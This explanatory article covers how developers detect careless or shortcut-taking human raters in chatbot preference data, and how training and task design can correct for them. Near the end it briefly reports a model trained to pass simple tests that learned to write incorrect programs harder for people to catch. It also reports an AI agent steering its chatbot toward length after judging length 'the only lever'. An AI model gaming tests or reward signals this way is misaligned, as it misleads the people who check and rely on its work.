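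Occasional carelessness is harder to catch. A rater who reads 70% of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest fails 15% of control items and has a 44% chance of passing five in a row. The chance of passing every control item drops to 4% after about 20 of them. If one item in 20 is a control, the rater will have labeled 380 real pairs by then, about 114 of them at random.

The difficulty of the test items matters too. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues almost always marked down off-topic answers but missed many factual errors. A planted factual error is a better test of reading, but careful raters sometimes miss those, so dismissing people for missing one will lose some good raters. Regular raters may also learn to recognize the test items, as the *Time* voters did with reCAPTCHA's control word.

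Chatbot users are harder to test than paid raters. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that a company can't choose its users' questions or require users to label the same thing twice. It could secretly replace one of the two answers a user is comparing with an off-topic one, but that would mean giving customers useless text to check up on them.

### Repeated and swapped pairs

Another check is to show a rater the same pair again later and see whether they make the same choice. The developer can also swap which answer appears on the left.

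| Rater's habit | Same choice when the pair returns | Same choice when it returns with sides swapped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

Showing an annotator the same comparison twice doesn't distinguish a firm opinion from a rigid habit, since both can produce the same label each time. Swapping the positions of the two answers the second time exposes annotators who always click on the left, but those who always pick the longer answer pass with or without the swap.

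Careful raters can also fail a check that repeats pairs, because people change their minds about close pairs. If a rater has a 60% chance of choosing A each time they see a pair, they will make the same choice twice only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random clicking. Repeats therefore work best on pairs with a clear winner. Each repeat also takes time the rater could have spent on a new pair.

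If the developer already shuffles the sides, they can find raters who favor one side without repeating any pairs. A rater with no side preference would click on the left in at least 40 of 50 shuffled pairs less than once in 80,000 tries.

### Agreement between raters

When several people label the same item, a developer can look for raters who often disagree with the rest. This works well if the item has a right answer. On open-ended questions, the developer may end up removing thoughtful people with unusual tastes, since even the committed students recruited by Zhao and colleagues agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

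Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall chatbot rankings that raters' votes imply. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which chatbots are better overall, so a user whose votes imply a very odd ranking may be clicking at random. Chatbot Arena already does something similar when it compares each user's votes with the historical pattern to find anomalies.

Statisticians have a more systematic way to use agreement. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the true labels and each rater's error rates at the same time. In a simple version for two-way choices, it works like this:

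1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater matches that guess.
3. Recalculate the truth, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A rater who is right a share p of the time gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). That weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one excellent rater can outvote five mediocre ones. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, so people who click at random don't affect the result, and no one has to identify them in advance. The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

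### Minimum reading time

A developer can also reject votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this check in *RSI Arena*, where ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model and people compared the chatbots' answers on a website and at a conference. The agents had three more days to improve their chatbots using the votes, and people then compared the new versions.

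The researchers counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers. If most votes from one browser failed this test, they rejected all votes from that browser. They also removed other votes they considered noisy and mixed in attention checks, which were comparisons with one off-topic answer.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary votes cast | 1,685 | 1,444 |
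| Votes accepted | 1,291 (77%) | 1,319 (91%) |
| Attention checks passed | 100 of 102 (98%) | 161 of 167 (96%) |

In the first stage, the filters rejected nearly a quarter of the votes, yet people failed only 2% of the attention checks. One likely reason is that an off-topic answer is obvious even to someone who votes too fast to have read everything. The high pass rate is good evidence that few people clicked blindly, but we can learn little from it about how many were skimming.

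Reading time is also an imperfect measure of care. Someone who leaves the page open while answering the phone will pass a minimum-time filter, but a person may fail it by voting sensibly within seconds after seeing from the first line that an answer doesn't address the question asked. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy when people checked an AI's figures. If the required time increases with answer length, the filter will also remove more votes on long pairs, leaving short pairs overrepresented among the accepted votes.

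The accepted votes still strongly favored longer answers. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters may have used length as a shortcut, but some of the weaker chatbots also gave very short answers that may have deserved to lose. A minimum reading time can't separate the two explanations, since someone can wait long enough and still choose by length.

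At least one agent concluded from its votes, which had passed every check, that length was "the only lever" and changed its chatbot to write more. The chatbot that improved most went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508. Some of that improvement was probably real, since it remained large after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

### Using a stronger and a weaker model

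Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each item, but usually only one user sees a given pair of chatbot answers. Cai and Li avoid this problem by taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Users who click at random will pick the stronger model's answer half the time, while users who read both answers should pick it more often. The company doesn't need to know which answer was better in any particular comparison.

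Their formula is

P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here P is the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer, and μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick it. Attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for someone who always clicks at random to 1 for someone who always votes with care. The formula is the earlier one for random clicks, with η in place of 1 − e.

Suppose μ is 0.8 and a user picks the stronger model's answer in 34 of 50 comparisons, or 68%. The formula gives η = (0.68 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. But with only 50 votes, any η from about 0.2 to 1 would fit this record reasonably well.

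Information about other users helps narrow this down. Suppose 80% of users are attentive, with η = 0.98, and 20% are casual, with η = 0.2. An attentive user then picks the stronger model's answer 79% of the time, and a casual user 56%. A record of 34 out of 50 is slightly more typical of a casual user, but there are four times as many attentive users, so this user has a 75% chance of being attentive. If the record were 30 out of 50, the chance would be less than 4%.

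The company doesn't know how many users are casual, so an algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. It calculates each user's chance of being attentive, as above, then uses those chances to update its estimates of how many users are casual and how attentive each group is. When the estimates stop changing much, the company ranks the users and drops the least attentive. Dawid and Skene also used this technique, which is called expectation-maximization.

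Cai and Li tested the filter on simulated users, typically 400 with 50 comparisons each. When a user was paying attention, a reward model chose the answer. Otherwise, a coin toss chose it. Cai and Li then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, either on all the votes or on those of the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

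| Source of prompts | Simulated users | Win rate, all votes | Win rate, filtered votes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% casual | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% casual | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

The filter helped in all four settings, although it threw away a fifth of the data. In further simulations, the best number of users to drop depended on how many were casual, because a strict filter also leaves less data to train on.

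These gains are encouraging, but no real person voted, and the simulated users were careless only in the way the formula assumes. The method can find people who vote at random, but it wasn't tested on people who take shortcuts.

The method also needs a clear difference between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter. Dropping the users who really were the least attentive would have raised it to 67%. At μ = 0.8, it takes about 25 votes to tell a fully attentive user from one who always clicks at random, with a 5% chance of error either way. At μ = 0.55, it takes roughly 1,100, far more than most users would cast.

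That is awkward for developers, because they usually want two answers from models like the one they are training. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data works best when it comes from the current family of models. Comparing a new version of a chatbot with an old one might satisfy both needs, but only if the new version is much better.

Users also ask different things. Someone who mostly asks easy questions that both models answer well might pick the stronger model only 60% of the time, even when reading carefully. A company that assumes μ = 0.8 for everyone would estimate this user's attentiveness at 0.33 and might drop them. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. They also acknowledge that one person's attention may vary, for instance falling when the answers are long.

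### What does a quick answer mean?

Response times might also show how strongly a rater prefers one answer. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option by enough to decide. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version:

chance of choosing the better answer = σ(2aΔ)

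average decision time = a × tanh(aΔ)/Δ

Δ is the gap in quality, and a is the threshold, meaning how much evidence the person wants before deciding. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The time covers only the decision, without the reading that comes first. With a = 1, in arbitrary units of time, the formulas give:

| Gap | Choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---:|---:|---:|
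| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, but the average response time falls by almost a third. Response time therefore adds the most information when nearly everyone chooses the same answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, under the same model of choice, a reward model can adapt to a new kind of rater using choices and response times together, which isn't always possible with choices alone.

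People who don't care also answer quickly. In the model, they have a low threshold. A rater with a = 0.2 who sees a gap of 1 chooses the better answer only 60% of the time and takes 0.04 units of time. The basic method of Sawarni and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same threshold. It scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average time, which here gives a gap of 5, making the hurried rater's preference appear five times as strong as it is. RSI Arena would throw out the same votes for being too fast.

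*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing each rater only with themselves. It ranks a rater's choices by speed and trains the reward model to score the answers further apart when the choice was faster. With simulated response times, it matched the performance of ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried using real response times from MultiPref, a collection of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, but the version of the method that used them performed poorly. The workers had also filled in reasons and other ratings for each comparison, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took. Reading time adds more noise, because a worker can spend minutes reading two long answers and only seconds choosing between them.

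Agreement among raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference. MultiPref has four labels for each comparison, and training the reward model to put larger gaps between the two responses' scores when raters agreed more raised its score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Using raters' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time may still help catch impossibly fast votes, but there is little evidence yet that it can measure effort or preference in chatbot comparisons.

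### Shortcuts that pass the checks

Most of these checks look for someone who stands out, so they work poorly when many raters are careless in the same way. Suppose five people label the same 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in half of them. Two people read carefully, but three always pick the longer answer, so the longer answer always wins the majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method starts from that vote, so it estimates that the three are right every time and the two careful raters only half the time. It then gives the careful raters a weight of zero, and further rounds don't change the result.

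Cai and Li's method can fail in the same way. If the stronger model writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, someone who always picks the longer answer will pick the stronger model 80% of the time. At μ = 0.8, this person gets a perfect attentiveness score. The company could avoid this by choosing pairs so that the stronger model's answer is the shorter one half the time, but it would first have to suspect that annotators were choosing by length.

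Random clicks are hard to spot because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a careless vote often looks just like an honest vote on a close or subjective pair, since both can go either way. Dropping the pairs that split the raters removes honest differences of taste along with the careless votes. If the developer keeps those pairs, some will contain an error that the raters missed, and Xing showed that the developer can't tell which from the votes alone.

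### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters who copy answers from the same chatbot also share a shortcut. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to summarize text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had seen answers they thought came from a language model, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Only five had used automated detection tools.

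Both figures are for written answers. A click on one of two answers has no writing style to examine, so the share of preference votes that come from chatbots could be higher or lower than either figure. Some researchers in the survey had disabled copy and paste or added CAPTCHAs. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a determined worker can get around them, for example by photographing the screen.

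Checking agreement with experts may even favor workers who cheat. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 crowdworkers labeled texts from published studies. Although the researchers disabled copy and paste and screened for bots, the workers agreed with the studies' human coders less than language models did. On tasks like these, a worker who secretly copied a good model's labels would look more reliable than an honest one. The copied labels might also be more accurate, which is fine if the task has right answers, but copying defeats the purpose if the developer wants to know what people prefer.

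Zhang and colleagues propose giving raters credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers can't account for. The developer first has a chatbot answer the questions, then groups them by whether it chose A or B. Within each group, a rater's score is how often they agree with another rater on the same question, minus how often the two raters' answers match on different questions.

Suppose that, on the questions where the chatbot chose A, honest raters also choose A 70% of the time. Two honest raters' answers to different questions then match 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree 75% of the time on the same question, they score 0.17 (0.75 − 0.58). A rater who copies the chatbot says A to everything in this group. The copier's answers match an honest rater's 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier scores zero, as does a rater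 who clicks at random.

This method was tested on two collections of subjective labels, with simulated cheats and answers from five language models. It was the most robust of the methods compared on mixed groups of honest raters and cheats. It works less well when the cheats use a different model from the developer's. It could also miss someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's, though most lazy raters wouldn't make that much effort.

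The same arithmetic should work for other shortcuts, though Zhang and colleagues tested only chatbots. If the developer grouped the pairs by whether the longer answer was A or B, someone who always picked the longer answer would score zero too. The developer still has to guess which shortcut to test for. Several people also have to label each pair, so the method can't be used on most votes by chatbot users.

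### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can rarely see which of these checks a company uses. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences used to train models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than AI.

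Lambert's description of buying labels gives some idea of what happens in private. A typical contract delivers a new batch each week for six weeks, and a small contract costs about $500,000. The developer and the supplier use the early batches to refine the instructions, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of these batches for poor quality. Companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

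Public projects disclose more about their screening. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described how they screened their contractors, and Huang and colleagues published how many votes they rejected. Chatbot Arena has said it uses bot detection and limits daily votes from each IP address. But Zhao and colleagues point out that these filters do more to stop bots than to separate careful voters from careless ones.

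To check whether the developer rejected the right votes, outside researchers would need the rejected votes themselves, not just a count. They could then have experts judge the same pairs and see whether the filter had removed careless clicks or unpopular opinions.

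## What can training and task design do about it?

Filtering leaves some careless labels in the data, so developers also need ways to train on imperfect labels and to design tasks that produce fewer of them. To correct for careless raters who click at random, a developer only needs to know how common they are. But if careless raters share a shortcut, the developer needs to know what the shortcut is or have some labels made without it.

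### Correcting for random clicks

Chowdhury and colleagues change the penalty that a model receives for each label during training. If random noise flips a known share ε of the labels, the new penalty is

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × L(label) − ε × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(label) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty for the recorded choice, and L(opposite label) is the penalty there would have been if the rater had chosen the other answer.

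Suppose a careful rater would choose A, and the reward model scores A one point higher than B. The ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. If 30% of raters click at random, they flip 15% of the labels, and the average penalty rises to 0.46. Correcting for the flipped labels changes the penalties to 0.10 for A and 1.53 for B. With 85% of votes for A and 15% for B, the average is 0.31, the same as if no labels had been flipped.

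Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which had flipped labels. The reviews' average sentiment score was 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 without it. When they trained a separate reward model first, the scores were 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without it. But this was an easy test, because they had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

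The correction had less effect when Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu ran a harder test in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained a chatbot on about 20,000 comparisons and measured how often it beat one trained on the original labels. A 50% win rate means the flipped labels did no harm.

| Labels flipped at random | No correction | Correction for the known flip rate | Separate weight for each label |
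|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The correction is right only on average, and it makes individual penalties more extreme. With 30% of labels flipped, training with the correction needs about six times as many labels to do as well as training on clean ones, and the researchers didn't add any labels.

The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the predictions of the model being trained. It also beat ordinary training when they had flipped no labels (52.8%), so some of its advantage comes from something other than undoing their flips. A reward model judged all these comparisons, and its biases may have affected the results.

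A single label is limited evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the true gap between two answers, and started from even odds that the label was flipped, would still misjudge whether it was flipped 27% of the time when the gap is 1 and 5% of the time when the gap is 3.

### Why the correction fails for shortcuts

Suppose that 30% of raters always pick the longer answer. As shown earlier, the reward model then gives a better answer about 0.75 extra points and a longer one about 0.7. The labels contain as many errors as they would if these raters clicked at random, so a developer might well apply the same 15% correction. That would raise the bonus for quality to 1.46 points and the bonus for length to 1.39, because a uniform correction increases every score difference, including those the shortcut created.

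Luo and colleagues found the same thing in simulations where flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The uniform correction brought the size of the learned preferences closer to the truth, but not their direction. The error in direction was 0.592 with the correction and 0.591 without it.

A developer can instead estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* does using features such as the answers' length. After the researchers flipped 40% of labels in a pattern that depended on the answers, a small model trained with the uniform correction picked the better answer 47.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The feature-based method reached 70.8%. However, the simulated flips followed the same kind of formula that the method assumes. The method's length features record how long the answers are and how much their lengths differ, but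 not which one is longer, so it can learn that raters make more mistakes on long pairs but not that they favor the longer answer.

### Adjusting for length and style

Chatbot Arena deals with length by estimating its effect on votes and then removing it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

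For length, the style difference is A's length minus B's, divided by their total. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The calculation estimates γ and the chatbots' strengths together, and the ranking then uses only the strengths. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena's published value of γ for length in 2024 was 0.249 after standardizing the differences, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning.

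LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena, first adjusted its ranking for length, headers, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. In RSI Arena, adjustment removed nearly all of the gap between NVIDIA's own chatbot and the best one trained by an AI agent. Their scores were 1,182 and 1,161 before adjustment, and 1,095 and 1,094 after.

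A developer could do the same with a reward model by including a length term in training and dropping it when scoring answers. In the example above, this would remove the 0.7-point bonus for length.

A longer answer may actually be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. In that case, adjusting for length removes some of the credit for accuracy.

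*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) looked for evidence that adjusting a ranking for formatting, length and language improves it, using about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. The paper recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, which seems right when nobody knows how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake.

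The results were better for an AI judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that adjusting the judge's scores for length made them agree more closely with Chatbot Arena. However, Arena voters also favor longer answers, so their votes are an imperfect standard.

An adjustment also covers only the features someone has listed. Arena later added emoji and tone through *sentiment control*, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With this adjustment, Grok-3 fell on the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another arena that adjusts for loading time, which could matter a lot to users in a hurry.

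### Removing a named bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues removed biases from an already trained reward model. To correct for length bias, they collected short and long versions of correct math answers and averaged the model's internal activations for each version. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents length. Before scoring a new answer, they subtracted the part of its activations along this direction.

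This reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It helped both older models that favored long answers and newer ones that had learned to penalize them. After the change to reduce the effect of hedging, the reward models still preferred a direct answer to a hedged one on questions they could judge correctly, but preferred the hedged one on questions they got wrong.

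Biases toward agreeing with the user and toward the style of particular language models were harder to remove. The researchers suggest that these biases are entangled with features of good answers, so removing one direction may also remove something useful or let the bias reappear elsewhere. Someone also has to think of making a separate set of contrasting examples for each bias.

### Combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones

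A developer can measure the bias in hurried raters' labels without knowing its cause by having careful raters label some of the same pairs. Suppose hurried raters choose the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 of those pairs, the hurried raters choose it 71% of the time and careful raters 58%, a difference of 13 points. Subtracting those 13 points from 70% gives a best estimate of 57% for all 10,000 pairs.

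Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to each step of training. Full correction removes the bias on average, but it is noisy when there are few trusted labels. Their method therefore corrects only part of it:

share of the bias corrected = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the bias that the less trusted labels cause in the training step, n is the number of trusted labels, and S measures the noise in the trusted labels that can't be predicted from the less trusted ones. If B² is nine times S/n, the method corrects 90% of the bias. If B is close to zero, it corrects almost none of the bias, because a correction would mostly add noise.

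They tested it on a public preference dataset, treating 5% of the labels as trusted and replacing the rest with choices by a smaller reward model, which tended to make mistakes involving length and formatting. The smaller model's choices matched the original labels 82% of the time. Training on the trusted labels alone gave 66% accuracy, pooling all the labels gave 71%, and the new method gave 76%.

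These gains are promising but partly unexplained. The method also reached 71% when the cheap labels came from an untrained model that agreed with the trusted ones only half the time. Such labels should contain no useful information, so something else must have contributed to the gain. In every test, the cheap labels came from another model or from random flips of the original labels, so the results don't show whether the method works on labels from hurried people.

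The trusted labels must also be free of the bias. If the careful raters like long answers too, the method will treat that preference as correct. So every remedy for directional error depends on someone who identifies the bias or provides labels without it.

### Skips, ties and fewer questions

Changing the task can prevent some careless labels. The simplest change is to let people skip, but it matters how skipped votes are handled. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which describes a contest between AI-built video games, leaves them out of the ratings. Huang and colleagues count a tie, or a vote that both answers are bad, as half a vote for each side.

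A tie button is useful for raters who have read both answers and found them equal, but it doesn't replace a skip button. Suppose 73% of careful raters prefer answer A, and 30% of all raters don't want to read the answers. If those 30% skip, A's share stays at 73%. If they click "tie" and each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A's share falls to 66%, the same as if they had clicked at random.

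*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports survey experiments in which respondents who put in little effort were especially likely to choose "no opinion". Yet leaving that option out did not make answers less consistent over time. A skip button may therefore improve the data less than hoped, and some people will use it to avoid giving an opinion they have.

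Asking less often could also help. *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) found that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. A set of 1,000 votes, half of them random, is about as informative as 250 careful votes. A chatbot with that share of random votes could ask a quarter as often and still collect about as much information if its users then read both answers, though no experiment shows that they would.

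### Smaller questions and equal work

A developer can split one broad question into narrower ones, some of which have right answers. "Which response is better?" might become "Does each response answer the question?", "Is the date correct?" and "Which do you prefer?" Only the third is a matter of taste, and the developer can check annotators' answers to the first two with control items and majority votes.

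In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues asked people comparing chatbots that write in Basque to judge content and language separately, because a chatbot can give a sensible answer in poor Basque. A third question, about overall quality, appeared only when the first two judgments conflicted. About 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences in an online arena over 14 days.

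The researchers didn't compare this with asking a single question, so nobody knows whether it made the votes more accurate. It also gave hurried voters a reason to name the same winner twice, since naming different winners meant more work. Asking everyone all three questions would remove that reason, but would make every vote longer.

The same reasoning applies wherever one answer leads to extra work. If a thumbs-down opens a form, designers could make a thumbs-up open one of the same length, or remove the form. Delaying the follow-up questions made answers more accurate in the German telephone survey. Beck and colleagues suggest having a second group of workers make the corrections.

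### Showing raters an AI's criticism

Some errors take so long to find that a better-designed question isn't enough. An AI system can help by pointing out possible errors for the rater to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

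These contractors were paid to look for bugs. A user who wants to get back to work may accept the critique without checking it, as many workers in Beck and colleagues' study accepted wrong figures from an AI. The label would then record the AI's judgment as a person's. A developer could measure how often this happens by sometimes showing paid raters a false critique.

### Paying for care

Paid raters will read more if careful work pays better. A bonus for each control item they get right could encourage this, but it may have to be large. Suppose reading a pair takes two and a half minutes, the rater values their time at $15 an hour, and one pair in 20 is a control item. Suppose also that reading raises the chance of passing the control item from 50% to 95%. The rater can't tell which pair it is, so they have to read all 20, which costs them $12.50 in time. Reading pays only if the bonus is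 at least $28. If one pair in four were a control item, less than $6 would be enough, but then a quarter of the work would produce no new labels. The bonus that made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment was worth an average of 7.5 pence per worker. The threat of losing future work could provide the same incentive more cheaply.

An employer who has no correct labels to check against can pay raters for agreeing with each other, but paying for simple agreement can reward careless work. Suppose raters mark chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and 80% are acceptable. Two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of answers, while two who mark everything as acceptable agree on all of them and earn more.

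*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves this by paying raters for how often they agree on the same item minus how often their answers match on different items. The same subtraction catches raters who copy a chatbot. The table shows what each rater earns per item if full agreement pays $1 before the subtraction.

| What both raters do | Agree on the same item | Match on different items | Pay for agreement alone | Pay after subtraction |
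|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read carefully | 82% | 62% | $0.82 | $0.20 |
| Mark everything acceptable | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0.00 |

Raters who agree without examining the items match just as often on different items as on the same one, so subtracting those matches cancels their pay. Under the theory's assumptions, no rater can earn more by being the only one to stop trying, and no other stable arrangement pays raters more than effort and honesty.

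That guarantee fails if raters can coordinate on something visible. In preference comparisons where A is better half the time and longer half the time, two careful raters would score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Two raters who always choose the longer answer would always agree on the same pair and match half the time on different pairs, so they would score 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the scheme would pay them more for ignoring quality. Grouping the pairs by which answer is longer, as described earlier, would cancel this advantage.

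A badly chosen reward can be worse than none. The organizers of the Basque arena offered prizes for activity, which gave people a reason to vote often but no reason to read what they were voting on. The prizes brought in more votes but also attracted dishonest users who cared more about quantity than quality. Sainz and colleagues found and banned such users with simple rules and manual review, but don't report how many they found or how many votes they removed.

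Users who aren't paid need a different reason to be careful. In Scale AI's arena, the chat interface suggests that the user switch to the model they voted for. An honest vote can therefore get the user better answers for the rest of the conversation. This should work best when the difference between the two models is large enough to notice.

### Replacing the hurried rater

A developer can avoid human haste by asking an AI model to choose between answers. The model can label thousands of pairs cheaply, and its labels don't suffer from fatigue or a rush to reach a website. But Frankel and colleagues note that AI judges often favor long and flattering answers. Many of these judges learned from human preferences, so some of this bias may come from hurried raters. Their mistakes are also consistent, so collecting more labels from the same model won't average them out.

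Agreement with people doesn't prove that an AI judge is accurate, either. In RSI Arena, scores on WildBench, a test that an AI judge grades, correlated at 0.95 with human voters' ratings of the chatbots. But those voters strongly favored longer answers, and they ranked the chatbot with the best score on a 2026 math competition eighth out of ten. An AI judge could match the voters by sharing their preference for length.

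A program can check answers to math and coding problems directly. Length and tone don't affect the result, but mistakes in the answer key or tests do. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, it learned to write incorrect programs whose errors were harder for people to catch.

Developers can also combine exact checks with an AI reward model. Frankel and colleagues did this when training a model on grade-school math problems, using exact checks for some problems and the reward model for the rest. The model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the training problems had exact checks, and 75.2% when 30% did. This works only if the checked problems resemble the others, and there is no exact check for whether a reply to someone in grief was kind.
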